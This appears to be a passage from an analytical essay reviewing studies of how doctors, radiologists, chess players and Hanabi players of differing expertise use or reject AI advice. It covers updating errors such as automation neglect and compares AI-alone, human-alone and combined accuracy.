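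Still, in each of those cases a professor saw a correct recommendation and decided against it. A diagnosis from three months earlier is a poor guide to what a doctor thinks now, so it makes sense to ignore it and count every final diagnosis that contradicted a correct AI recommendation. By this count, the professors rejected 27 to 29 of 285 correct recommendations, or about 10%. The senior residents rejected 4–5% and the junior residents 11–12%.

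The professors' rejection rate now looks much like that of the junior residents, and the doctors in between had the lowest rate. Allen and Choudhury found the same pattern at the IT help desk.

Another result from the ear study counts against any general reluctance among professors to take advice. The doctors also judged whether the eardrum was inflamed, and on this question professors and senior residents were about equally accurate both without the AI (87.0% and 87.6%) and with it (91.7% and 91.4%). If seniority itself made doctors resist advice, the professors should have gained less here too.

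There were only three professors, so one unusually stubborn person could explain their high rejection rate. At the residents' rate, they would have rejected about 14 of the 76 recommendations, and a single professor could account for the other 12. The study's significance tests don't allow for this because they include chance variation between pictures but not between doctors. Every doctor also worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement may have come from three more months of training, which would have helped the residents most.

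The "correct" recommendations may also not all have been correct. Two ear specialists had labelled both the training pictures and the 100 test pictures, and nobody checked their labels against another kind of evidence. The AI therefore learned to draw the line between health and disease where these two specialists did, and a professor who drew it elsewhere would be marked wrong for a difference of opinion. This may well have happened. The doctors' most common mistake was to diagnose a perforation or fluid where the specialists had seen neither, and the professors got more than a fifth of the pictures wrong on their own, although the two specialists had agreed on every one.

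### Endoscopists looking for early cancer

Disputed labels are less of a problem in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer and the abnormal tissue that precedes it in 96 videos of the condition, with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. Specialist pathologists had confirmed the answer for every case from tissue samples. The AI was right in 85% of the decisions that the researchers analysed.

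| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 201 of 282 (71%) | 509 of 752 (68%) |
| Correct with AI | 208 of 282 (74%) | 562 of 752 (75%) |
| Final answer wrong although the AI was right | 46 of 240 (19%) | 119 of 640 (19%) |
| The same, counting only cases where the first answer was wrong | 41 of 57 (72%) | 113 of 183 (62%) |

Overall, experts and non-experts went against the AI equally often when it was right. The last row is a stricter test because it leaves out the many cases in which the endoscopist and the AI agreed from the start. In the remaining cases, experts were somewhat more likely to stick to a wrong answer, but with only 57 cases, a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

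These endoscopists, both experts and non-experts, rejected well over half of the correct recommendations that differed from their first diagnosis, while the ear doctors rejected at most a quarter. The cause was common to both groups of endoscopists. The AI's markings may have been hard to read. In some videos they flickered on and off, and when endoscopists did change a wrong answer to a right one, the marking had usually been steady. In interviews, the endoscopists often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

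The experts were more confident in their diagnoses than the non-experts, whether or not the AI was right, and Roser and colleagues suggest that this confidence led them to rely too much on their own judgment. Dislike of the system is unlikely to explain why the experts rejected its advice, because they rated its usability higher than the non-experts did, at 86 out of 100 against 74.

Oddly, experts in the study were reportedly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer when the AI gave the same answer (p = 0.042). Roser and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, but that would mean experts gave up their own correct opinion because a machine shared it. A simpler explanation, which also fits the ear doctors, is that people sometimes see a picture differently the second time.

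The finding is also weak. When the AI was right, experts changed their answer 21 times, five of them for the worse. Non-experts changed theirs 76 times, six of them for the worse. A second reported result, that non-experts were more likely to be corrected by the AI, has the same p-value because it uses the same data but counts the changes for the better (70 of 76 for non-experts and 16 of 21 for experts). An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of 0.056. Both groups rarely left a correct answer that the AI supported. Experts did so in five of 183 cases and non-experts in six of 457.

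The experts had only somewhat more experience than the non-experts. They averaged 15 years of clinical practice against the non-experts' ten, and both groups saw similar numbers of Barrett's patients each year. The group sizes are also uncertain, because the paper reports four experts and 18 non-experts, but at 48 videos each, the decision counts would fit six and 16.

Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" in the AI would have produced about 16% more correct assessments. This overstates the gain because it leaves out the 55 decisions in which the endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong. Following the AI every time would have raised correct decisions from 770 to 880 out of 1,034, a gain of about 11 percentage points. Both groups therefore still lost a lot of accuracy by not following the AI.

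### Physicians with a chatbot

Every doctor in the ear and gullet studies received the AI's advice, but a physician using a language model has to ask for it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial in which some physicians could use GPT-4 on difficult diagnostic cases and others had only conventional reference sources. Access to GPT-4 did not improve the physicians' reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians. Jackson and colleagues list this trial among the nine with similar results for experts and non-experts, since neither group gained.

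The trial shows that the physicians failed to benefit from a chatbot that was better at diagnosis than they were, but not at what point the benefit was lost. They may have rejected good advice, or they may never have seen it, because a physician who asks a chatbot a narrow question, or no question at all, may not see the diagnosis it would have given.

In ordinary practice, too, clinicians can miss AI advice without having rejected it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya used a tool called AI Consult mainly for difficult or unclear cases and might not open it if a case looked familiar. More cases look familiar to experienced clinicians, so they would get less of its advice. At Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, reviewers often rated an AI's recommendations for 461 virtual visits above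 the physicians' own decisions. But according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI matches, sometimes beats physicians*, the researchers couldn't confirm that the physicians had looked at the recommendations before deciding.

Agreement with a chatbot can also be misleading. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, clinicians used a diagnostic assistant based on GPT-4 either before or after giving their own opinion. When the assistant worked independently, its answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of a sample of cases. When it was given the clinician's diagnoses first, it included all three in 48%. An expert who gives an opinion first may therefore have nothing to reject because the AI agrees, even if its independent answer would have been different and better. Beforehand, 91% of the clinicians said they were open to using AI for complex reasoning, and 99%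 said so afterwards.

Physicians can also be right to reject AI suggestions often. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports an experiment in which the AI's diagnosis was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, so a physician could have rejected more than a third of its suggestions without rejecting a correct one. Accepting every suggestion is risky. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians averaged 84.9% with accurate AI advice and 73.3% when some of it was flawed.

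The trial by Goh and colleagues is also old for a study of this technology. Medical Economics lists later comparisons in which language models beat physicians at gathering information, diagnosing complex cases and recommending treatment. If models become more accurate but physicians keep using them as they used GPT-4, physicians will miss out on more correct diagnoses each year.

### Advice labelled as coming from an AI

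*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty received the kind of advice a specialist gives a colleague. They rated the advice equally highly whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate in both cases.

This is good evidence against a special dislike of AI among these doctors. They may still have taken too little advice, since the national security professionals also treated the two sources alike and took little from either. Testing whether seniority matters would also require giving the same advice to residents.

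Specialists can be reluctant to follow AI advice even when they recognise that it is good. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on wrong advice, but mostly kept to their own judgment in both cases. Since all the participants were dermatologists, the study can't show whether less specialised doctors would have relied more on the AI.

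In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists rated summaries and treatment recommendations for depression lower when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than another psychiatrist. Recommendations averaged 2.44 with the AI label and 2.73 with the human one. Correctness made a much bigger difference, with averages of 3.37 for correct recommendations and 1.80 for incorrect ones. For summaries, the gap between labels was larger, at 0.41 points, and the gap between correct and incorrect ones was smaller, at 0.65. A drop of 0.29 points might tip a close decision against an AI's recommendation, but it would seldom be enough to make a psychiatrist reject one that was clearly right.

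## Why did radiologists gain nothing on average from an AI that beat most of them?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023 working paper, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked radiologists for probabilities as well as decisions. This let them compare how much radiologists changed their probabilities after seeing an AI's prediction with how much they should have changed them. Counting accepted and rejected recommendations doesn't show how a doctor weighed the AI's evidence against their own.

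The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 program trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each of several abnormalities.

Agarwal and colleagues showed every radiologist the X-ray, but randomly varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results). The radiologist then gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or the middle of the chest. Most such findings can't be confirmed by a routine test, so the study relied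 on five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, and counted a finding as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, and combining its predictions with a radiologist's in a statistical formula raised the score to 0.88.

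When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%. But their average error, the distance between their probabilities and the specialists' answers, was 0.226 without the AI and 0.229 with it, a difference well within chance. Clinical history reduced the error by 4%, so the radiologists could use information that the AI didn't have.

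Dislike of the AI doesn't explain this result well. In a survey after the experiment, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Before starting, they had learned how the AI compared with radiologists and looked at its output for 50 example patients. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, and the participants were as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same scans.

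### Where the AI helped and where it hurt

Radiologists gained nothing on average because their gains and losses cancelled out. They improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when its prediction fell in the uncertain middle range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and hurt those who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

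Someone who reasons perfectly can't expect to do worse by receiving extra information, because they can always give it no weight. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the two sources wrongly, and Agarwal and colleagues used an equation to work out how:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from one's own reading)

*Odds* are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 0.30 is odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often the AI makes this prediction for patients who have the finding than for patients who don't. A ratio of 6 is fairly strong evidence for the finding, a ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so when b and d are both 1 the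 equation multiplies the radiologist's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is correct if the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's.

The number b is the weight that the radiologist's final answer gives to the AI's evidence, and d is the weight it gives to their own reading. Both should be 1, because two independent pieces of evidence add up, so the weights don't have to total 1 as they do in an average. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI's evidence less weight than their own, which is called *automation neglect*. The opposite error is *automation bias*, which researchers have found among readers of mammograms.

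In the version of the equation that fits best, b is 0.26 and d is 0.87. Suppose a radiologist's own probability is 0.30 and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6. Leaving out a constant that the fitted equation also contains, and assuming independent evidence, the calculation goes as follows:

| | Correct updating (b = d = 1) | Estimated behaviour (b = 0.26, d = 0.87) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from the radiologist's own reading | 0.43 | 0.48 |
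| The AI's evidence multiplies the odds by | 6 | 1.6 |
| Final odds | 2.57 | 0.76 |
| Final probability | 0.72 | 0.43 |

If the radiologist acts on anything more likely than not, the AI should change the decision, but it doesn't. This radiologist would need a likelihood ratio of about 17 to get past 50%, when 2.3 should be enough.

Real radiologists recommend follow-up at a lower probability than that, however. The median participant treated a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.33. At that threshold, 0.43 is enough to change the decision, but neglect still matters for a radiologist who starts lower. If the radiologist's own probability is 0.10, the same prediction should raise it to 0.40 and lead to follow-up, but the estimated behaviour raises it only to 0.19, which is below the threshold.

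The size of the neglect is less certain than these calculations suggest. Agarwal and colleagues also ran the analysis with recalibrated readings, which correct each radiologist's probabilities for running too high or too low. This gave a b of 0.59 and a d of 0.62, so the radiologists seemed to underweight both sources about equally. With these values, the radiologist in the table would end at 0.63 instead of 0.43. The equation fits the recalibrated data much less well, which is a reason to prefer the original estimates. Still, the evidence that radiologists discount the AI in particular is weaker than the evidence that they don't get enough out of it.

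### Counting the same evidence twice

Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI made some readings worse. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough. In the example, with d at 1, any b between 0 and 1 gives an answer between 0.30 and 0.72. If this partial adjustment is enough to change the decision, the full adjustment would have changed it too, so underweighting loses some of the AI's benefit but does no harm.

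This guarantee requires d to be exactly 1. At 0.87, radiologists also become slightly less sure of their own reading after seeing a prediction, which could make them get a few borderline decisions wrong. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.87 as close enough to 1. They also fitted a version of the equation in which neglect is the only real mistake. That version predicts that the AI would help across its whole range of predictions, including the middle range, where it actually did harm.

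The harm comes from a second mistake, called *signal dependence neglect*. The radiologist and the AI assess the same X-ray, and often the same cloudy patch raises both their probability estimates. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence counts the patch twice.

Treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding and the AI gives one patient a 35% chance of it. To someone who knew nothing else about the patient, that would be evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 3. But the radiologist has already seen the X-ray and put the chance at 40%. If the AI has picked up everything the radiologist noticed and more, and its percentages are reliable, the best estimate is now 35%. Treating the prediction as independent evidence instead raises the radiologist's estimate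 to 67%. Even with the estimated b and d, it rises to 48% when it should have fallen.

The data show this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' probabilities rose on average after they saw it, although correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the individual readings by what correct updating required:

| Compared with treating the AI as independent evidence, the correct move was | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI | Change if updating had been perfect |
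|---|---|---|---|
| In the same direction, and at least as large | 24.7% | −0.111 | −0.238 |
| In the same direction, but smaller | 53.8% | +0.033 | −0.009 |
| In the opposite direction | 21.5% | +0.043 | −0.083 |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, the observed changes add up to almost exactly zero, because a large gain on a quarter of the readings offset small losses on the rest. Perfect updating would have reduced the average error by about 0.08, or more than a third. That figure is a rough estimate of the improvement the radiologists missed, because the "correct" moves come from a statistical model trained on a few hundred patients.

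Radiologists may also have made the simpler mistake of taking the AI's predictions at face value. In one part of the experiment the predictions averaged about 31%, while the specialists found each abnormality in only 13–17% of patients. A radiologist who took a prediction of 35% literally would have overestimated the risk, even without any confusion about overlapping evidence. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the AI's numbers. The answer matters for training because people can probably learn what the numbers mean more easily than how to allow for overlap.

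### Who should read which case?

If radiologists can't combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment well, a hospital may do better by assigning each case to either the radiologist or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to assign cases when the AI's prediction comes first and determines who handles each one. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and the AI's at nothing, and varied the cost of a missed finding.

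The resulting rule is to let the AI decide alone when it is confident, and to send uncertain cases to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should handle almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As misses become more expensive, radiologists take over up to half of the cases, mostly without the AI's help. Showing radiologists the prediction is rarely the best option. It helps them when the AI is confident, but the AI alone does even better in those cases. Radiologists also take about 4% longer when they see its predictions.

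The most accurate assignment of cases reduced harm from wrong decisions and saved $5 of radiologist time per case, compared with having unaided radiologists read everything. If radiologists updated perfectly on the AI's prediction, they would see it in every case they handled, so the advice to keep the two apart follows entirely from their mistakes in updating. Later proposals to separate the roles of AI and radiologist start from the same idea.

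The rule has practical problems. It treats one abnormality at a time, but a real X-ray may show several, and the AI may be confident about only some of them. Radiologists who know they receive only uncertain cases may also read them differently. The calculation also leaves out legal responsibility for cases no human sees.

### How much depends on the answer key

Whether the AI beat most radiologists depends on whose judgment counts as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists with the participants' own consensus, the AI was more accurate than only 43–48% of participants, and showing its predictions made readings slightly worse. But when they kept the specialists and used their average probability instead of a yes or no, the AI slightly improved readings.

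Neither answer key is clearly right. The specialists had more experience with chest scans, but there were only five. The participants' consensus drew on about 16 readings per case, but if most participants shared a mistake, that mistake would count as correct and the AI's answer as wrong. The AI's average effect was small under every key, and its mid-range predictions still did harm, so these results are more reliable than the 78% figure.

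### Years of experience made no visible difference

The experiment shows that experts neglect an AI's evidence, but it doesn't compare them with novices, because all the participants were qualified radiologists. Medical students might have had the same b of 0.26, or a lower one. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory research in which ordinary people also respond too little to new information and overlook overlap between sources, so these may be general human failings that medical training doesn't correct.

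Yu and colleagues (2024), in a secondary analysis cited by Agarwal and colleagues, studied 140 of the same radiologists across 15 diagnostic tasks. On a 100-point scale of error, the AI's effect ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, when unaided errors ran from about 6 to 14 points. But Yu and colleagues couldn't predict who would gain. How much a radiologist benefited didn't depend on having more than six years of experience, specialising in chest radiology or having used AI tools before.

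Skill on the task didn't predict the gain either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on separate sets of patients, the relationship between them wasn't statistically significant. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more when both were measured on the same patients, but a radiologist who has an unlucky run of unaided readings will usually do better on those patients the second time, which makes the AI seem to have helped. Studies that sort people by their unaided scores and report that the weakest gained most may have the same problem. Sorting people by training avoids it.

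These results are evidence against the idea that the most senior experts waste the most good advice, at least among practicing professionals. They don't rule it out, because Yu and colleagues measured how much radiologists improved, not how often they rejected the AI's advice.

Their analysis also showed a gain for some radiologists. Those with middling or better unaided scores improved by about 0.02 to 0.07 in AUC, a measure that ignores whether the percentages are too high or too low. The AI seems to have helped them rank patients even though their stated probabilities got no more accurate. A hospital that only needs to know which scans to look at first might therefore benefit.

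### Novices and experts reading brain MRI

Schramm and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, did compare experts with novices. In *The Expertise Paradox*, they gave 40 difficult brain MRI cases to four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents, and four neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal radiology training. Each reader described the main abnormality in words and listed up to three possible diagnoses. The language model GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on the patient's details and that reader's description, and the reader could revise their list. A list counted as correct if it included the true diagnosis.

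The published results, as given in AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, were:

| | Neurology and neurosurgery residents | Radiology residents | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 43.2% | 59.6% | 83.1% |
| Correct with GPT-4.1's suggestions | 62.6% | 74.4% | 87.5% |
| Gain | 19.4 points | 14.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Net share of missed diagnoses recovered | 34% | 36% | 26% |
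| Language models alone, using this group's descriptions | 63.2–67.1% | 71.8–77.6% | 78.8–83.8% |

The neuroradiologists' gain was about seven readings out of 160, small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.086). But they had missed only 17% of the diagnoses to begin with, and they recovered about a quarter of those, compared with roughly a third for the other groups. Most of the difference in gains therefore comes from how much room each group had to improve, and reluctance could explain only a little of it.

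GPT-4.1 was probably also less accurate than the neuroradiologists needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best overall of the three models in the last row, so GPT-4.1 probably scored below 83.8% with the neuroradiologists' descriptions, and perhaps below the neuroradiologists' own 83.1%. They were right not to adopt all of its suggestions. With its help they outperformed every model on its own, whereas the X-ray readers mostly failed to outperform their AI even with its help. The residents without radiology training scored about the same as the models, and would have done roughly as well by copying the AI's list.

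The neuroradiologists also had a better list of suggestions to choose from than the novices did. The model never saw the scans, so its suggestions depended on the readers' descriptions, and the neuroradiologists wrote more correct and complete ones.

*LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox* reports that some readers rejected correct suggestions, and fewer gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. In one case, GPT-4.1 correctly suggested progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a viral brain disease, to both a neurosurgery resident and a neuroradiologist, but only the resident benefited.

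An AI can also be good at one part of a diagnosis and poor at another. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, a study of 127 brain tumours, board-certified radiologists put the right diagnosis first in 69.3% of cases, compared with 50.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the model's top three included the right diagnosis in 85.0% of cases, compared with 80.7% for the radiologists. A board-certified radiologist would do well to consider the diagnoses on the model's list but ignore their order. Trainees put the right diagnosis first in 48.0% of cases, about as often as the model, so they had less reason to ignore its order.

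Novices can also lose accuracy by relying on AI too little. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on head CT scans, with an AI whose advice was right 80% of the time. Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, partly because correct advice was four times as common, as in the tutoring study. Both experts and novices struggled to judge when to rely on the AI.

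### A 2019 program and current systems

CheXpert is seven years old and gave the radiologists only a list of percentages. Some current tools draft the whole report. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation of one such tool, made by the company Aidoc, on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images. When clinicians worked from Aidoc's drafts, clinically significant discrepancies in reports fell by 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays. *Real-World Study* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that radiologists working alongside an AI detected more brain aneurysms.

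So it is no longer safe to generalise that radiologists gain nothing from AI, if it ever was. The improvement may come from better AI, but the form of the advice has also changed. Radiologists who get a list of percentages have to add the AI's view to the report themselves, whereas a draft report already contains that view unless they remove it. Drafts should therefore make radiologists less likely to reject correct advice, but may make them more likely to accept wrong advice.

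The AI's confidence still seems to matter with newer systems. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with a language model's help. The model's high confidence was associated with correct decisions. If better systems are justifiably confident more often, fewer cases will fall in the uncertain range where CheXpert did harm.

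However, neglect would reduce accuracy more with a better AI, because radiologists would be discounting stronger evidence. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 5% and a much better AI makes a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 100. Correct updating, again assuming independent evidence, would raise the probability to 84%. With the b and d that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it would rise to only 20%. Radiologists may learn to give a better system more weight than they gave CheXpert.

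## What happens when strong players get a stronger machine as adviser or partner?

The radiology results depend heavily on whose answer counts as correct, and years on the job are a poor measure of skill. Both problems are smaller in chess. Every tournament player has an Elo rating, a number based on past results that predicts how well they will score against others. Chess programs, known as engines, have been stronger than any human for about two decades. If the most skilled people fail to use good advice most often, researchers should be able to see it in chess.

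### Centaur chess

In centaur chess, players may consult an engine at any time but choose their own moves. An online "freestyle" tournament in 2005 made the format famous. Entrants could use any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with engines, but two American amateurs using three computers won.

Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, thought the amateurs had won because they had a better method for working with their machines. "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone," he wrote, in a passage that *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes. He found it more remarkable that the amateurs had also beaten strong players who had machines but a worse process. This was only one tournament, and his remark doesn't explain what the grandmasters did wrong. They may have overruled their engines too often or just used them less thoroughly.

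*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) draws on much more data. It compares the results of 112 players in centaur or engine tournaments with the same players' results in ordinary chess. In engine tournaments, the engine plays alone, but people choose and tune it.

In ordinary games, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, the same advantage had no detectable effect on winning and lowered the chance of losing by only about two percentage points. The engine's rating made no detectable difference either.

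Some players were still consistently better than others at centaur chess. A player whose past centaur results were one standard deviation better was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win the next centaur game. But this skill was unrelated to the player's ordinary rating. Krakowski and colleagues suggest it involves choosing engines, adjusting their settings and building databases for them. They searched widely but found no account of how people add value in engine tournaments.

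Strong players did no worse in centaur games than weaker players, and lost slightly less often. This might suggest that they didn't often overrule their engines wrongly. But strong players' own moves are also better than weaker players', so they could have overruled their engines more often without it showing in the results. Krakowski and colleagues measured who won and how good the moves were, but not which engine suggestions the players turned down.

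The players in the sample had an average rating just above 1,800, and their engines averaged 3,155. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but these ratings predict that an 1,800-rated player would score about one point in 2,400 games against such an engine. A player with that rating who overrules the engine nearly always chooses a worse move. The simplest explanation of the centaur results is therefore that most players followed their engines most of the time, so their own strength had little effect.

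The strongest players may also have lost interest in centaur chess. Its players' average rating was 2,462 in 2005, close to the 2,487 in ordinary games, but fell to 1,928 by 2014. Krakowski and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only games from 2005 to 2008, and their findings held.

### What a human adds to today's engines

The gap has since grown. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) gives a rating of 3,641 for Stockfish 16, a free engine. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best player in history, peaked at 2,882. At that strength, he would be expected to win 12 of 1,000 games against the engine.

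Correspondence chess is the best place to see whether humans still contribute anything, because players may use engines and have days to think about each move. The latest world championship final began in December 2024. By the International Correspondence Chess Federation's 2026 congress, players had finished 54% of the games, and all of those were draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

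Correspondence world champions used to win more of their games. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a correspondence player. By the 27th final, three wins and 13 draws were enough for first place, as the *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament* standings show.

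Human judgment evidently decides few games now between finalists who all have engines. Humans may still add something, but perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so improving on a move that was already good enough doesn't change the result. Some of the unfinished games may also have a winner, since players can agree to a draw early but have good reason to play on in a difficult position. Still, correspondence players now need a very good reason to choose their own move over the engine's.

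Weaker players may have better reason than strong ones to reject an engine's move. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences engines recommend are often too demanding for most players, especially non-experts. A sacrifice may be the best move if the player finds the next five moves, and a blunder otherwise. In centaur chess, the engine can supply those five moves too, but a player who studies with an engine and then competes without it has to find them alone.

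To test whether stronger players follow engine advice less, researchers would need to show strong and weak players the same suggestions and count how often each group rejects them. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) came close, giving some participants about 18 suggested moves a day for three days, with or without reasons, but it excluded expert players. The chess evidence therefore covers how well people play with an engine, not how often they reject its advice. It shows that playing strength no longer matters much once everyone has an engine, and gives no sign that strong players do worse than weak ones.

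### A good move that looked like a mistake

Strong players sometimes misjudge a machine's best ideas. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was one a professional would hardly have considered. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move.

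The commentators were only watching a match, but a professional advised to play move 37 would probably have refused. A beginner might well have played it, not knowing it was strange. The professional's knowledge of how people play Go would have been a disadvantage here.

But odd moves can also be bad. In the fourth game of the same match, AlphaGo played several that were mistakes, and Lee won. An expert who had decided after move 37 to trust every odd move would have been wrong about these, having lowered their acceptance threshold without improving their discrimination. Experts who grade AI outputs for training have the same difficulty with answers that are correct but unfamiliar.

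Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to improve discrimination directly, by teaching chess grandmasters some of a machine's ideas. The machine was AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. The method had several steps:

1. Schut and colleagues searched the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that go with particular plans, using both the network and the program's search through possible moves. They kept each pattern as simple as possible.
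2. They discarded patterns that didn't help another program choose moves, since these would be hard to teach.
3. They also discarded patterns that contained nothing beyond what they could find in human games.
4. For each remaining pattern, they picked chess positions that illustrated it and turned these into puzzles.

Four top grandmasters then tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and were tested again. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where they were already attacking. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, this was the only plan that kept its advantage.

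All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson than before it. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. Schut and colleagues think that human players, unlike AlphaZero, are taught by other people which ideas usually matter in which positions, and so overlook ideas that don't seem to belong.

Only four players took part, so the result shows that such teaching can work but not how well it works in general. The grandmasters might also have learned something simpler than the concepts. After seeing a series of surprising solutions, a strong player could do better on the next puzzles just by looking for a surprising move. Ruling this out would require including some later puzzles whose answer is an ordinary move.

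### Hanabi, where the machine is a partner

A chess engine's move is equally good whoever plays it, but in a cooperative game a move's value depends on whether the partner understands it. Much of the research on this uses Hanabi, a card game in which players work together to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see their partner's cards but not their own.

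On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. A hint points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number, and the team has only eight hint tokens, which it can regain by discarding. Three wrongly played cards end the game. The maximum score is 25. Because hints are scarce, experienced players infer more from them than they literally state. For example, a hint that points out a single card often means "play this now".

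Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), had 29 people play three games with each of two programs. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game by practice, with a training method meant to make it work well with partners it hadn't trained with. Participants didn't know which program they were playing with, and a main aim of the experiment was to see which they preferred.

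The teams scored about equally well with both programs (p = 0.71), but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. After one game in which Other-Play ignored several hints, a participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Most of the hostility came from experienced players. Siu and colleagues classed 19 participants as experts and ten as novices by their self-rated experience on a seven-point scale. Both groups rated SmartBot about the same, but the experts rated Other-Play more than one standard deviation lower than the novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. The tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treated each person's three ratings of a program as if they came from three different people, but the gaps are large.

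Some players disliked Other-Play even though they did far better with it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot:

| Participant | Self-rated experience (out of 7) | Total over three games with Other-Play | Total over three games with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 7 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 6 | 70 | 35 |

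These players weren't judging the program by its results, since the scores alone gave them no reason to prefer SmartBot. Three games are too few to show which partner was better for any one person, because the order of the cards matters a lot.

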